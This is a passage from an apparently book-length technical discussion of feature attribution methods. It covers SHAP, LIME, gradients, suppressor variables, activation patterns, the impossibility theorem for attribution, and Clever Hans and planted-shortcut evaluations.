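One study trained networks on simulated data with known feature contributions. With standardised numerical features and the usual yes/no coding of categories, most methods' scores rose and fell with the true contributions, but those from plain gradients did not. However, when only 10 of 20 features mattered and their effects were linear, plain gradients separated those 10 from the rest almost perfectly, and better than several methods that had tracked the contributions well. This matches the loan example, where the coefficients show which features the classifier uses and the attribution scores show which ones made a difference for one applicant.

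Koenen and Wright conclude that disagreement comes mainly from using different baselines. Their simulations support this for the cases they cover, but include no correlated features or interactions. They also measured agreement using a correlation that ignores shifts and changes of scale, either of which can change the order of the features for a single input.

Methods can also differ in how they simplify a non-linear classifier. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe eight methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients, as ways of approximating a model near one input. The methods differ in which nearby inputs they use and how they measure approximation error. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that it usually makes little sense to ask which of two conflicting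 explanations is correct until someone has stated choices like these.

Recent measurements also show both agreement and conflict. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, the global top-ten lists from SHAP and LIME shared eight features, but two random lists of ten from the 17 features would share about six. Kendall's tau for the eight shared features was 0.43, too low to rule out chance with so few features. LIME's top feature ranked eleventh under SHAP.

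Attribution methods can also agree globally but disagree locally. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) compared two gradient-based methods on a network that analyses multichannel recordings. The methods gave very similar global rankings of the channels. The pulse channel was important overall, but the methods agreed relatively little on when it mattered.

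### How often models agree

People also compare the coefficients of a linear classifier with the attribution scores of a deep classifier trained for the same task. Any difference between the rankings may then come from the models as well as the methods.

In *Many Faces of Feature Importance*, Lai, Cai and Tan (2019) studied three tasks: classifying 12,000 Yelp reviews as positive or negative, doing the same for single sentences from film reviews, and telling genuine TripAdvisor reviews from fakes. They compared a linear support vector machine (SVM), XGBoost's boosted decision trees, and two neural networks, an LSTM and BERT. Each model has a built-in measure of importance. For the SVM, it is the size of the coefficient for each word in the text; for XGBoost, the average reduction in error from splitting on a word; and for the networks, the attention weights.

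They measure overlap with *Jaccard similarity*, the number of words that two top-ten lists share divided by the number of distinct words across both lists. The table gives the averages for Yelp and the approximate number of shared words each one implies.

| Models compared | Jaccard similarity | Shared words out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| SVM with L2 penalty and SVM with L1 penalty | 0.76 | 8.6 |
| SVM (L2) and XGBoost | 0.38 | 5.5 |
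| SVM (L2) and LSTM | 0.26 | 4.1 |
| SVM (L2) and BERT | 0.18 | 3.1 |
| LSTM and BERT | 0.21 | 3.5 |

The SVM and LSTM word lists were more alike when LIME produced both than when each came from the model's built-in measure, so some of the gap came from comparing coefficients with attention weights. Even with LIME, the lists were far from identical. Longer texts generally produced less overlap. Surprisingly, two models that predicted the same label did not reliably share more words than two that disagreed, and for fake reviews they shared fewer.

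*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found a similar result with SHAP on 20 data sets. Among pairs of models that made the same prediction, 76.8% differed in at least one of their top three features, and 8.0% had none in common. The larger figure includes even pairs whose only difference is that the third and fourth features swapped places. Such a swap can still matter. If logistic regression and XGBoost make the same prediction for a person, but sex is among the top three features only for logistic regression, a fairness audit could flag one model and pass the other.

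### Why agreement is weak evidence

On a linear classifier, the attribution methods are the same formula, so getting the same list from three of them provides no more evidence than getting it from one. On a deep classifier, the methods can also share a mistake. With a black baseline, for example, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and gradient times (input minus baseline) all miss a black cat's fur.

Developers can train a network so that explanation methods agree more about it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) does this by including agreement between the methods in the training objective, which lets developers control how much the methods disagree. High agreement on such a network is partly a result of that training, so an auditor can't treat it as independent support for the explanations.

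*XALIGN* (2026), which compares LIME with two versions of SHAP, makes a more modest claim for agreement between methods. It argues that agreement lowers the chance that an explanation is an artefact of one technique, but does not prove that the relationship the model has learned is correct or causal. The claim about artefacts is reasonable for methods that work differently, but applies less to the two versions of SHAP because both estimate Shapley values.

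Methods can describe the model correctly and still agree that a feature is important when it has no association with the label. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) proves that most of the methods it studies give non-zero importance to such a feature, called a suppressor variable. Agreement between methods also doesn't guarantee that their scores predict the effect of changing a feature. In Xie and Al-Moubayed's experiments on a language model, rankings from three attribution methods had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another but matched the measured effects of interventions poorly.

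## Features with large scores and no information about the label

A suppressor variable improves a classifier's predictions even though it has no association with the label. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is associated with high blood pressure but is equally common at every age. Suppose the disease adds 15 points to a patient's blood pressure, and each year of age adds half a point. A healthy 40-year-old has a reading of 120 and a healthy 70-year-old has 135, so a reading of 135 could come from a healthy 70-year-old or a sick 40-year-old. Subtracting half the patient's age gives 100 for both healthy patients and 115 for the sick one. A good linear classifier therefore gives age a negative coefficient. A doctor who thought this coefficient described the disease would wrongly conclude that it mostly affects young people.

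### How a suppressor earns its weight

Wilming and colleagues start from an example in a 2014 paper on brain imaging by Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues. The label z is either 1 or −1, and the classifier sees two features:

x₁ = z + noise
x₂ = the same noise

A classifier given only x₂ does no better than chance, and one given only x₁ makes mistakes whenever the noise outweighs z. But x₁ − x₂ equals z, so the best linear classifier has weights of 1 and −1, and ranking by absolute weight gives the two features the same rank.

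In a more realistic version, the noise in the two features is normally distributed and only partly shared. It has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of c. The weights of the best classifier are then proportional to

(1, −c·s₁/s₂)

The ratio c·s₁/s₂ is the slope of the line that best predicts the noise in x₁ from x₂, so the classifier subtracts this prediction from x₁. With s₁² = 0.8, s₂² = 0.5 and c = 0.8, the weights are about (1, −1.01). The subtraction cuts the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.288, and accuracy rises from 86.8% with x₁ alone to 96.9% with both features.

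Keeping only the top-ranked features doesn't reliably remove suppressors, because a suppressor can rank above an informative feature. For example, with a correlation of −0.8 and noise variances of 1 and 0.15, the suppressor's weight is twice that of the informative feature.

### Which methods credit the suppressor

If x₁ = −0.2 and x₂ = −1.0 in the version with weights of 1 and −1.01, x₁ on its own slightly favours the negative class. But because x₂ is strongly negative, the noise in x₁ probably is too, so z is probably positive. The score is −0.2 + 1.01 = 0.81, which corresponds to a 99.6% probability of the positive class.

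Wilming and colleagues derive formulas for the scores that a range of methods give to the features of such a classifier. The table lists the scores from these methods for the example, with permutation importance measured by the loss of accuracy.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient, gradient, LIME (up to a common factor) | 1 | −1.01 |
| Partial dependence (slope) | 1 | −1.01 |
| SHAP, treating features as independent | −0.20 | 1.01 |
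| SHAP, with values that fit the known feature | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Nearest counterfactual (change needed) | −0.40 | 0.41 |
| Permutation importance (percentage points) | 46.9 | 16.0 |
| M-plot | rises with x₁ | flat |
| FIRM | 0.97 | 0 |
| Activation pattern, Cov(x)w | 1.29 | 0 |

A *counterfactual explanation* gives the smallest change to the input that would flip the decision. A *partial dependence plot* shows, for each value of x₂, the classifier's average output when x₂ is set to that value in every example. An *M-plot* instead shows the average output over only the examples that already have that value. *FIRM*, the feature importance ranking measure, is the standard deviation of the M-plot's curve over the data.

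SHAP in its usual form attributes more than the entire positive score to x₂, although x₂ has no association with the label. For permutation importance, shuffling x₂ lowers the original classifier's accuracy to 80.9%, below the 86.8% of a classifier trained without x₂, because the original classifier now subtracts noise unrelated to the noise in x₁.

Wilming and colleagues attribute the zeros to these methods' use of correlations in the training data. Using the correlations is necessary here but not sufficient, because the second version of SHAP uses them too and still gives x₂ the larger score. The methods that score x₂ at zero also compare one feature at a time with the classifier's output, on naturally occurring data. The classifier has subtracted everything about the noise that x₂ can predict, so its output is statistically independent of x₂ and these comparisons give x₂ a score of zero.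 The second version of SHAP differs because half of its score for x₂ comes from adding x₂ when x₁ is already known, which makes x₂ very informative.

The Shapley value of x₂ can also be zero, depending on what v(S) measures. If v(S) sums each feature's weight times its correlation with the label, x₂ scores zero because its correlation is zero.

### Activation patterns

The weights describe how to get from the features to the label. The 2014 paper proposed looking in the other direction, at how each feature varies with the classifier's output. Write each feature, measured from its mean, as a multiple of the output plus a remainder:

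xⱼ = aⱼ · (w·x) + remainder

Least squares gives aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, w·x) / Var(w·x). The denominator is the same for every feature, and the covariance with a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the covariances. The list of all the aⱼ is therefore proportional to

Cov(x)w

where Cov(x) is the table of covariances between the features. This list is the *activation pattern*. In the example, x₁ has a variance of 1.8 (1 from the label and 0.8 from noise), x₂ has a variance of 0.5, and their covariance is 0.506. The pattern for x₁ is 1.8 × 1 − 0.506 × 1.01 = 1.29, and for x₂ it is 0.506 × 1 − 0.5 × 1.01 = 0. If the features were uncorrelated and had equal variances, the pattern would simply be a multiple of the weights.

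For *linear discriminant analysis* (LDA), the pattern has a very simple form. LDA is a linear classifier that assumes the same covariance matrix S within each class. If d is the difference between the two classes' mean feature values, its weights are w = S⁻¹d. The covariance of the whole data set is S plus a term for the gap between the classes, S + p(1 − p)ddᵀ, where p is the share of one class. Multiplying by the weights gives

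Cov(x)w = d + p(1 − p)·d·(dᵀS⁻¹d) = [1 + p(1 − p)·dᵀS⁻¹d] · d

The square bracket contains a single number, so the pattern is proportional to d. A pure suppressor has the same mean in both classes and scores zero, as Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, point out for LDA without regularisation. (Differences between class means also give researchers directions to study inside language models.)

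This also means that anyone can compute the pattern of an LDA classifier, up to scale, by subtracting one class average from the other, without training the classifier.

### A benchmark with a known answer

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) tested more methods in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, using small images in which they knew which pixels carried information about the label. Each 8 × 8 pixel image combined a signal, a distractor and correlated noise. The signal depended on the label and appeared in the upper left and lower left corners. A distractor unrelated to the label appeared in the upper left and upper right, and the noise covered the whole image. The upper right corner therefore contained no information about the label, but a classifier could use it to remove the distractor from the upper left.

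The researchers generated 100 data sets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them. At the highest strength, the classifiers were almost always right. They then scored each explanation method by the area under the ROC curve, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen pixel with signal gets a higher importance score than a randomly chosen one without signal.

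When the signal was strongest, activation patterns and FIRM scored close to a perfect 1. LIME and permutation importance levelled off at about 0.6, slightly above the 0.5 expected from guessing. SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation fell in between, even though this version of SHAP accounted for correlations. Permutation importance and relevance propagation gave much more importance to the upper right corner, which contained only the distractor, than to the lower left, which contained signal but no distractor. The methods did even worse when the researchers removed the lower left signal, which made the classifiers rely more on the distractor.

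The success of activation patterns is less impressive because they estimate the signal pattern, and the benchmark's correct answer is the set of pixels where that pattern isn't zero. Haufe helped to invent activation patterns and is also an author of the benchmark. The low scores of the other methods are more informative, because they show how wrong a user could be in reading a saliency map as a map of where the classes differ. It is unclear how often this happens with real data. Wilming and colleagues say that the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate and may vary a lot between fields.

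### Patterns for deep classifiers

A deep classifier has no single weight vector to convert into a pattern, so Kindermans and colleagues (2018) proposed estimating a pattern for every unit in the network. Their *PatternNet* method passes these patterns back through the layers in place of the weights, while *PatternAttribution* uses them to determine how much relevance each unit passes back. For a linear classifier, PatternAttribution multiplies each weight by the corresponding entry of the pattern, so a suppressor whose pattern entry is zero gets a score of zero.

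Both methods did very well on the 8 × 8 images, where the networks had a single layer. But their maps for individual images closely matched their average maps and barely resembled the images themselves. Wilming and colleagues suspect that the statistics of the training data dominate these maps. According to Gjølbye and colleagues, both methods have also shown weaknesses on non-linear problems with suppressors.

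*PatternLocal*, the method that Gjølbye and colleagues introduce, works out a separate pattern around each input:

1. Fit a linear model to the classifier near the input, as LIME does.
2. Take real training examples and give those near the input more weight.
3. Compute the pattern of the linear model from the weighted covariances of these examples.

They illustrate it with three features built from two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, and a distractor d:

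x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d

The label is positive if s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The best classifier computes the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which uses x₃ only to cancel the distractor. At a point where s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, the gradient of this product is (1, 2, 1), so the suppressor x₃ receives the same score as x₁. The pattern is proportional to (1, 2, 0).

That exact zero assumes that the features have the same covariances near the input as in the whole data set. In a very small neighbourhood, the weighting makes the features almost uncorrelated, and the scores go back to those of the gradient. The neighbourhood must therefore be wide enough to include the correlation that the classifier uses, but narrow enough for the linear model to fit.

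Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on 40,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels, in which the label depended on shapes made of four squares. In the hardest version, the shapes moved and rotated. PatternLocal beat the other explanation methods on the non-linear tasks, but when the noise was correlated and the shapes moved, two simple edge detectors did as well or better. The comparison also favoured PatternLocal because the researchers tuned its four settings to bring its maps as close as possible to the correct ones on validation images, while plain gradients and DeepLIFT had no settings to tune. Someone explaining a real classifier couldn't tune the settings this way because they wouldn't have the correct maps.

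The second test used brain scans with artificial lesions. The error measured how far the importance would have to move to match the lesions, as a fraction of the greatest distance between two pixels. PatternLocal's error was 0.166, slightly better than LIME's 0.171 but much worse than Integrated Gradients' 0.101. PatternLocal had the lowest error only when the comparison was limited to regions with scores above 0.9. Gjølbye and colleagues consider this limited comparison more realistic because people often look only at the top regions, but it hardly supports their conclusion that the method "consistently outperforms" its rivals on both benchmarks.

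### Use in brain recordings

Electrodes pick up overlapping signals from many sources, so a decoder of brain activity may well use one electrode to remove noise from another's signal. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* (Angrick, Ottenhoff and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that turned brain activity into sound. The participant was a 20-year-old woman with epilepsy who had 119 electrode contacts in her brain. Forty LDA classifiers each predicted the loudness of one frequency band, choosing among nine levels. The researchers converted the classifiers' weights into activation patterns and averaged the absolute values. The highest values were in frontal areas, mostly for activity 150 to 200 milliseconds before the sound.

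The patterns support the claim that frontal activity varies most with the decoders' output. This differs slightly from Angrick and colleagues' conclusion that the decoders rely mainly on frontal activity, because a contact that a decoder used only to cancel noise would hardly show up in the patterns. There may have been few such contacts, because the researchers had kept only the 150 inputs that correlated most strongly with the loudness of speech, and that step tends to remove noise-cancelling inputs before training.

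*Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models* (Trocellier, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) examined classifiers that use scalp recordings to tell whether people are imagining a movement of the left or the right hand. An arrow on the screen showed participants which hand to imagine moving. The linear model combined LDA with *common spatial patterns*, a method that finds weighted sums of electrode signals whose power differs most between the classes. The researchers plotted the patterns for these sums instead of the weights, because an electrode's weight may serve to filter out noise. For the two deep models, they computed attribution scores with saliency maps, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT.

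Including the first half-second after the arrow appeared raised the accuracy of one deep model by 12.6 percentage points on a data set of 85 people. The attribution scores were highest in that half-second and over the parietal area, towards the back of the head. The linear model, trained separately for each person, was 67.8% accurate with that half-second and 67.9% accurate without it, and its patterns hardly changed for most people.

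Attribution scores alone couldn't show whether the parietal signal was a suppressor. Trocellier and colleagues therefore compared the brain's average response to left and right arrows and found that it differed, so the signal carried information about the label. It was a confounding signal, which would disappear in everyday use, when no arrow tells people what to imagine. They also warn that patterns and attribution maps measure different things, so some of the contrast between the linear and deep models may come from the methods. The models also received differently filtered recordings. The changes in accuracy are therefore better evidence than this contrast that the deep models exploited the arrow.

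### Is credit to a suppressor a mistake?

Haufe and colleagues propose a minimum requirement for attribution methods, the *statistical association property*. A method has this property if a non-zero score always means that the feature is associated with the label. By this standard, any non-zero score for x₂ is a false positive.

The classifier does depend on x₂. Raising x₂ by one unit while x₁ stays fixed lowers the score by 1.01, and shuffling x₂ lowers accuracy by 16 points. The coefficient therefore describes the model correctly, and it misleads only someone who reads it as information about the label. Haufe's group accepts part of this. Wilming and colleagues grant that knowing which inputs influence a model can help with debugging, and Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that developers may want to know which features the model uses so they can remove the rest.

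They answer that most people want explanations for other purposes. For example, if a hiring test scores one group of applicants five points too low and a classifier adds the five points back, group membership will have a large coefficient. An auditor could easily mistake this for favouritism, although the classifier is only correcting the test. Telling the two apart requires knowledge of how the data came about, which the coefficient doesn't contain.

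The statement "the model depends on x₂" is ambiguous. In the blood pressure example, editing the age field from 40 to 50 lowers the score by five points. But when a patient gets ten years older, their blood pressure also rises by five points, so the score stays the same. Haufe and colleagues use a similar case to question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. The classifier does use age in the sense of model dependence, where only the age field changes.

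The two sides disagree mainly about what a score should measure. "False positive" is fair if the score is offered as a list of symptoms, but misleading if the list is meant to show which fields the program reads. Wilming and colleagues suggest a compromise: keep only features that are both associated with the label and highlighted by an attribution method. That would suit a search for symptoms, but it would be a bad way to decide what to measure, since a hospital that stopped recording age would get worse diagnoses.

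Haufe and colleagues argue more broadly that researchers should define a correct explanation before they design a method to produce one. At present, they say, the algorithm often serves as the definition. LIME's inventors, for instance, never specified which features it should highlight. Satisfying axioms is not enough to make an explanation correct. SHAP's scores of −0.20 and 1.01 add up to the classifier's output, as completeness requires, but SHAP still assigns importance to the suppressor. Tests that delete features and look for a loss of accuracy don't solve the problem either, because deleting the suppressor, x₂, lowers accuracy. Haufe and colleagues recommend starting with what a particular user needs to know and stating it as a formal problem. Researchers would then design a method for that problem, analyse it mathematically and test it on data with known answers. A regulator asking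 whether sex unduly affects hiring decisions would therefore get a different method from a developer asking which inputs to drop.

This argument is persuasive, and it doesn't depend on accepting the statistical association property, which is too strict for some problems. In the staircase light example, neither switch on its own is associated with the light, so a method with this property would have to give both a score of zero. Wilming and colleagues regard such cases, where a real relationship cancels out, as "rather irrelevant in practice", but negation in language can produce them. In PatternLocal's own example, neither x₁ nor x₂ is individually associated with the label either, and Gjølbye and colleagues rightly count both as important.

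### What the pattern leaves out

A feature with a pattern of zero can still be important to the classifier. Removing x₂ because its pattern is zero and retraining the classifier would reduce accuracy from 96.9% to 86.8%.

The opposite error is also possible, because a feature the classifier ignores can have a large pattern. The flu classifier gives the Fahrenheit column no weight, but the Fahrenheit reading rises and falls with the output just as the Celsius reading does. Its pattern is 1.8 times as large because a degree Fahrenheit is a smaller unit. Dividing by each feature's standard deviation makes the two patterns equal, but it still credits the Fahrenheit column, which the classifier never uses.

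This matters for audits. If most dog pictures in a data set carry a watermark, the watermark will have a non-zero pattern for any classifier that recognises dogs well, even one that ignores watermarks.

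## Do high-scoring features change the prediction?

An auditor who suspects that a classifier depends on a watermark can edit the watermark, rerun the classifier and see whether the output changes. But most classifiers have too many features, and too many ways to change each one, to test every edit. People use attribution scores as a shortcut, expecting that editing a high-scoring feature will change the output. A theorem limits how far some attribution methods can justify that expectation, and experiments on classifiers with known dependencies show how well it holds in practice.

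### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider a user who has to choose between two claims about a model's behaviour near one input. For a loan applicant, the claims might be that a slightly higher income raises the model's output and that it lowers it. The user sees the attribution scores and applies any rule she likes to them, including one that involves tossing a coin. Two numbers describe how good the rule is:

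- *Sensitivity* is the probability that the rule answers "raises" when that is true, for the model on which the rule does worst.
- *Specificity* is the probability that it answers "lowers" when that is true, again for the model on which it does worst.

The theorem is that, for certain attribution methods,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the scores and answers "raises" at random 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, which is exactly at this limit. So in the worst case, using the scores is no better than guessing. If a rule is right at least 95% of the time for every model whose output rises, it is right at most 5% of the time for some model whose output falls.

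The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline value. It is *linear* if the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of the two models' scores. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

There are two further assumptions. First, the class of possible models must be rich enough that a model's behaviour near the input doesn't determine its behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition. Second, the baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. This happens, for example, when someone compares an applicant with the average applicant but asks about a raise of $1,000.

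The theorem limits what a user can conclude from the scores of methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. It would apply even if all the methods agreed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* misstates the result as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, so that disagreement between methods is unavoidable.

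### Two models with the same score

A model with a single feature is enough to show the problem. Completeness then fixes the SHAP score, because there is no other feature to share the difference with:

score = f(x) − average of f

Suppose f(x) = −x and the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, so the average output is 0. At x = −0.5, the output is 0.5 and the score is +0.5. Raising x lowers the output, although a user might take the positive score to mean the opposite.

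The score is correct as a comparison with the average. It is positive because x is below average and low values of x produce high outputs. Someone who knew that the model was linear could recover the correct slope, −1, by dividing the score, 0.5, by the difference between x and its average, −0.5.

This calculation fails once the model can bend. Compare f with a second model, g(x) = x + 1 − 4·max(0, x), which rises until x = 0 and falls steeply after that:

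| | f(x) = −x | g(x) = x + 1 − 4·max(0, x) |
|---|---|---|
| Output at x = −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average output | 0 | 0 |
| SHAP score at x = −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slope at x = −0.5 | −1 | 1 |

f and g have the same prediction and the same score, but opposite slopes. If a rule outputs "raises" with probability p when the score is 0.5, it is right about g with probability p and right about f with probability 1 − p. No rule can do better, because the prediction and the score are its only inputs.

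The proof extends this to any number of features by adding corrections to a model. Take two models that behave in opposite ways near the input, and choose a feature j whose scores differ between them. Then:

1. Add to one model a function of feature j alone that is zero near the input and has an average of m over the baseline inputs. The model's behaviour near the input doesn't change.
2. By linearity, the new scores are the old ones plus the scores of the added function.
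3. The added function uses only feature j, so SHAP and Integrated Gradients give j the function's whole difference from the baseline, 0 − m, and give the other features nothing. The score of j therefore falls by m.
4. Choose m so that the two models have the same score for j, and repeat for the other features.

The two resulting models have identical scores but behave in opposite ways. For Integrated Gradients with a single baseline, m is the added function's value at that baseline. The second assumption matters because, if every baseline value were close to the input, the added function would be zero there too and could not change any score.

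### From the worst case to trained networks

The theorem guarantees that a misleading model exists, but training might rarely produce one. The steep fall in g is there only to bring down the average, and there is no particular reason to expect a similar fall in a network trained on real data.

The simpler error, reading a score's sign as the direction in which increasing the feature would move the prediction, can occur even with simple models. With f(x) = −x, every input below zero gets a positive score although increasing x lowers the output, so the sign is wrong for half of all inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues also derive conditions under which the sign is wrong at least a quarter of the time. The same error was possible in the linear loan model discussed earlier, where income had a negative score for an applicant whom a higher income would have helped.

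To see how much this matters in practice, they trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets and used attribution scores for two tasks. One was *recourse*, finding how to change a feature to get a better output, as a rejected loan applicant might want to. The other was detecting whether a network relied on a feature it should ignore. SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than random guessing. They also tested plain gradients and LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover because their scores aren't complete. By definition, a gradient gives the right direction for a small enough change to a feature, but it may be wrong for a change large enough to reverse a decision.

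The theorem also applies most strongly to small changes in continuous inputs, and many features aren't continuous. A word is either in a review or not. If the baseline is the review without the word, the only possible change is to delete it, and for a model with one word the score is exactly the effect of that deletion. But with several words, Shapley values still can't show whether deleting one of them would change the output, as the example of "superb" and "brilliant" showed.

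Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then testing the model directly. To find out whether a higher income helps an applicant, the user runs the model on a range of realistic incomes and looks at the outputs. To check whether the answer holds across a neighbourhood of similar applicants, she can sample points from it at random. If a higher income hurts the applicant in 5% of the neighbourhood, 59 random points have a 95% chance of including at least one such case. LIME can take thousands of runs to explain a single prediction, so direct testing doesn't obviously need more runs.

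This seems to me the most useful part of the paper, except that it needs someone to supply the question.

An auditor who already suspects the watermark can test it in minutes, but an auditor with no particular feature in mind still needs a way to choose which features to test.

### How simple does a model have to be?

Later theoretical work accepts the theorem and asks which models are simple enough for attribution scores to be reliable.

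In *InstaSHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) trace SHAP's failures to interactions between features. They prove that SHAP passes every hypothesis test on a class of models if and only if the class has no interactions. They count features as interacting if their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects or if they carry overlapping information.

This result is compatible with the example of f and g, even though those models have only one feature and so can't contain interactions. Enouen and Liu treat a SHAP explanation as a function of the feature's value, not as a number for one input. At x = −0.4 the scores of f and g are 0.4 and 0.6, so a user who sees the scores at several inputs can tell the models apart. Plotting a feature's SHAP scores over its whole range is therefore much safer than reading a single score, at least where interactions are weak.

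Enouen and Liu also propose a practical check. A *generalised additive model* (GAM) adds up a separate function of each feature and has no interaction terms. If a GAM can match a black-box model's accuracy or reproduce its predictions, they consider SHAP generally trustworthy on that data set. If it can't, SHAP is probably hiding something. They compared neural networks with GAMs on several tasks:

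| Task | Neural network | GAM | GAM with some interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree species on a plot of land (accuracy) | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Bird photographs, 200 species (accuracy) | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |
| Bird photographs, 37 families (accuracy) | 81.8% | 53.7% | 66.8% |
| Hourly demand for shared bikes (error) | 6.59% | 17.4% | 6.23% |

In the bike data, the effect of the hour depends on whether it is a working day, which a sum of separate functions can't express. For the photographs, the simplest GAM added up scores from single patches. The gap in accuracy suggests that SHAP oversimplifies what the network does, though Enouen and Liu acknowledge that some of the gap may come from the GAM's design.

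Checking whether a GAM reproduces the network's predictions is better than checking whether it matches the network's accuracy. A GAM with the same accuracy shows only that the task can be done without interactions, and the network may still use them.

A model can also be simple in the sense of being nearly straight. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, study every method that is complete for a given baseline, linear, and gives zero to features the model ignores. They prove that the scores of any such method equal

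gradient × (input − baseline) + remainder

and, for methods whose scores don't jump when the model changes slightly, they limit the size of the remainder by the model's greatest curvature. A linear model has no curvature and no remainder. For f(x) = x + 0.1x² at x = 1, with a baseline of 0, the score is 1.1. Dividing by the distance from the baseline gives an estimated slope of 1.1, close to the true slope of 1.2. The more sharply a model can bend between the baseline and the input, the less this estimate is worth. ReLU networks bend abruptly, and although Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend their argument to them by smoothing the bends, the limit on the remainder grows as the smoothing shrinks.

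They conclude that the usual axioms are too restrictive and propose keeping only linearity and building attribution scores from simpler pieces. In their two-feature example, a feature's score is the model's output averaged over all values of the other feature. Dropping completeness doesn't by itself solve Bilodeau and colleagues' problem, because if a model uses only one feature, this score is the model's output, which is 0.5 for both f and g.

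Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reach a more sweeping conclusion. They start with all the models a user considers possible and keep those that make the observed prediction. An explanation rules out some of these, and they call it *informative* only if this lowers the set's Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how well the models in the set can fit random labels.

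By this standard, even a plain gradient is uninformative if the user knows only that the model is differentiable. A slope of 1 at an applicant's income doesn't show how the prediction would change if the income were a dollar higher, because the slope could change immediately. SHAP is also uninformative if the user knows only that the model is a decision tree. Gradients become informative if the user knows that the model's slopes and curvature are small, and SHAP becomes informative if the user knows that the tree is shallow. A developer can also make an explanation informative by guaranteeing that it holds throughout a region around the input.

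Günther and colleagues conclude that without such assurances, current local explanations are "meaningless", and they doubt that these explanations would satisfy the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act. "Meaningless" is too strong for some uses, because the gradient still correctly gives the effect of a very small change, which may be all that someone debugging a model wants to know. But the criticism holds for a loan applicant, who needs to know the effect of changes of a realistic size. An assurance about the region around her application would help her more than a more precise attribution score.

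### Clever Hans

Researchers can't determine from theory how often real classifiers are misleading in these ways. They need cases where they know what a classifier relies on, either because they confirmed it by intervention or because they planted it.

The best-known confirmed case is in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof, but was reacting to its questioners' body language.

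Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a Fisher vector image classifier that recognised horses well. This older design summarises small patches of an image and feeds the summary to a linear classifier. The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation to map which pixels counted towards "horse". In some photographs, the relevance was concentrated on a line of text in a lower corner rather than on the horse. The text was a tag naming the picture's source, and about a fifth of the horse photographs in the data set had one. The test photographs came from the same collection, so accuracy on them did not reveal the problem.

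The maps alone showed only that the tag might be driving the prediction. Editing the pictures confirmed that it was. When the researchers removed the tag from a horse photograph, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the picture "horse". A deep network trained for the same task did not rely on the tag, and its relevance maps highlighted the horse and rider.

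Thousands of maps are too many to check by hand, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also grouped similar ones automatically. Photographs that the classifier had recognised by the tag fell into different groups from those it had recognised by other cues. An auditor then has to inspect only a few examples from each group.

Attribution worked as it should here, but the conditions were favourable. The tag was visible, stayed in roughly the same place and obviously had nothing to do with horses. The example also doesn't show how many other cues the classifier relied on that the maps missed.

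### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can measure what an attribution method misses by planting a shortcut in the training data. They add an artificial feature that predicts the label, train a classifier, check that it uses the feature, and see whether the method ranks it at the top.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2022) did this for text in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* The simplest shortcut was a single added token that determined the label. In a harder version, a token affected the label only if another token was also present, and in another, the label depended on the order of two tokens. The last two are closer to real language, where the effect of "not" depends on the words that follow it.

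They trained BERT and an LSTM (an older kind of neural network for text) on data with these shortcuts and tested four families of methods: gradients, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and LIME. Some of the most popular configurations did poorly even on simple shortcuts. Scoring by the size of the gradient, which many researchers had considered too crude, worked very well for BERT.

That success doesn't transfer to every model. In the verb-agreement test by Arras and colleagues, gradient size also did well for BERT but scored little better than chance on a Llama model. A developer who uses such tests to choose a method should therefore plant shortcuts in the type of model she plans to explain.

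Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, went further by making sure a classifier had to use the planted feature. They reassigned labels so that the original content of an image or text became less useful, then changed the inputs in a way that matched the new labels. A classifier can reach high accuracy on such data only by using the change, so a correct explanation has to give it a large share of the importance. They tested saliency maps, attention weights and models that select part of the text as a rationale, and found shortcomings in all three.

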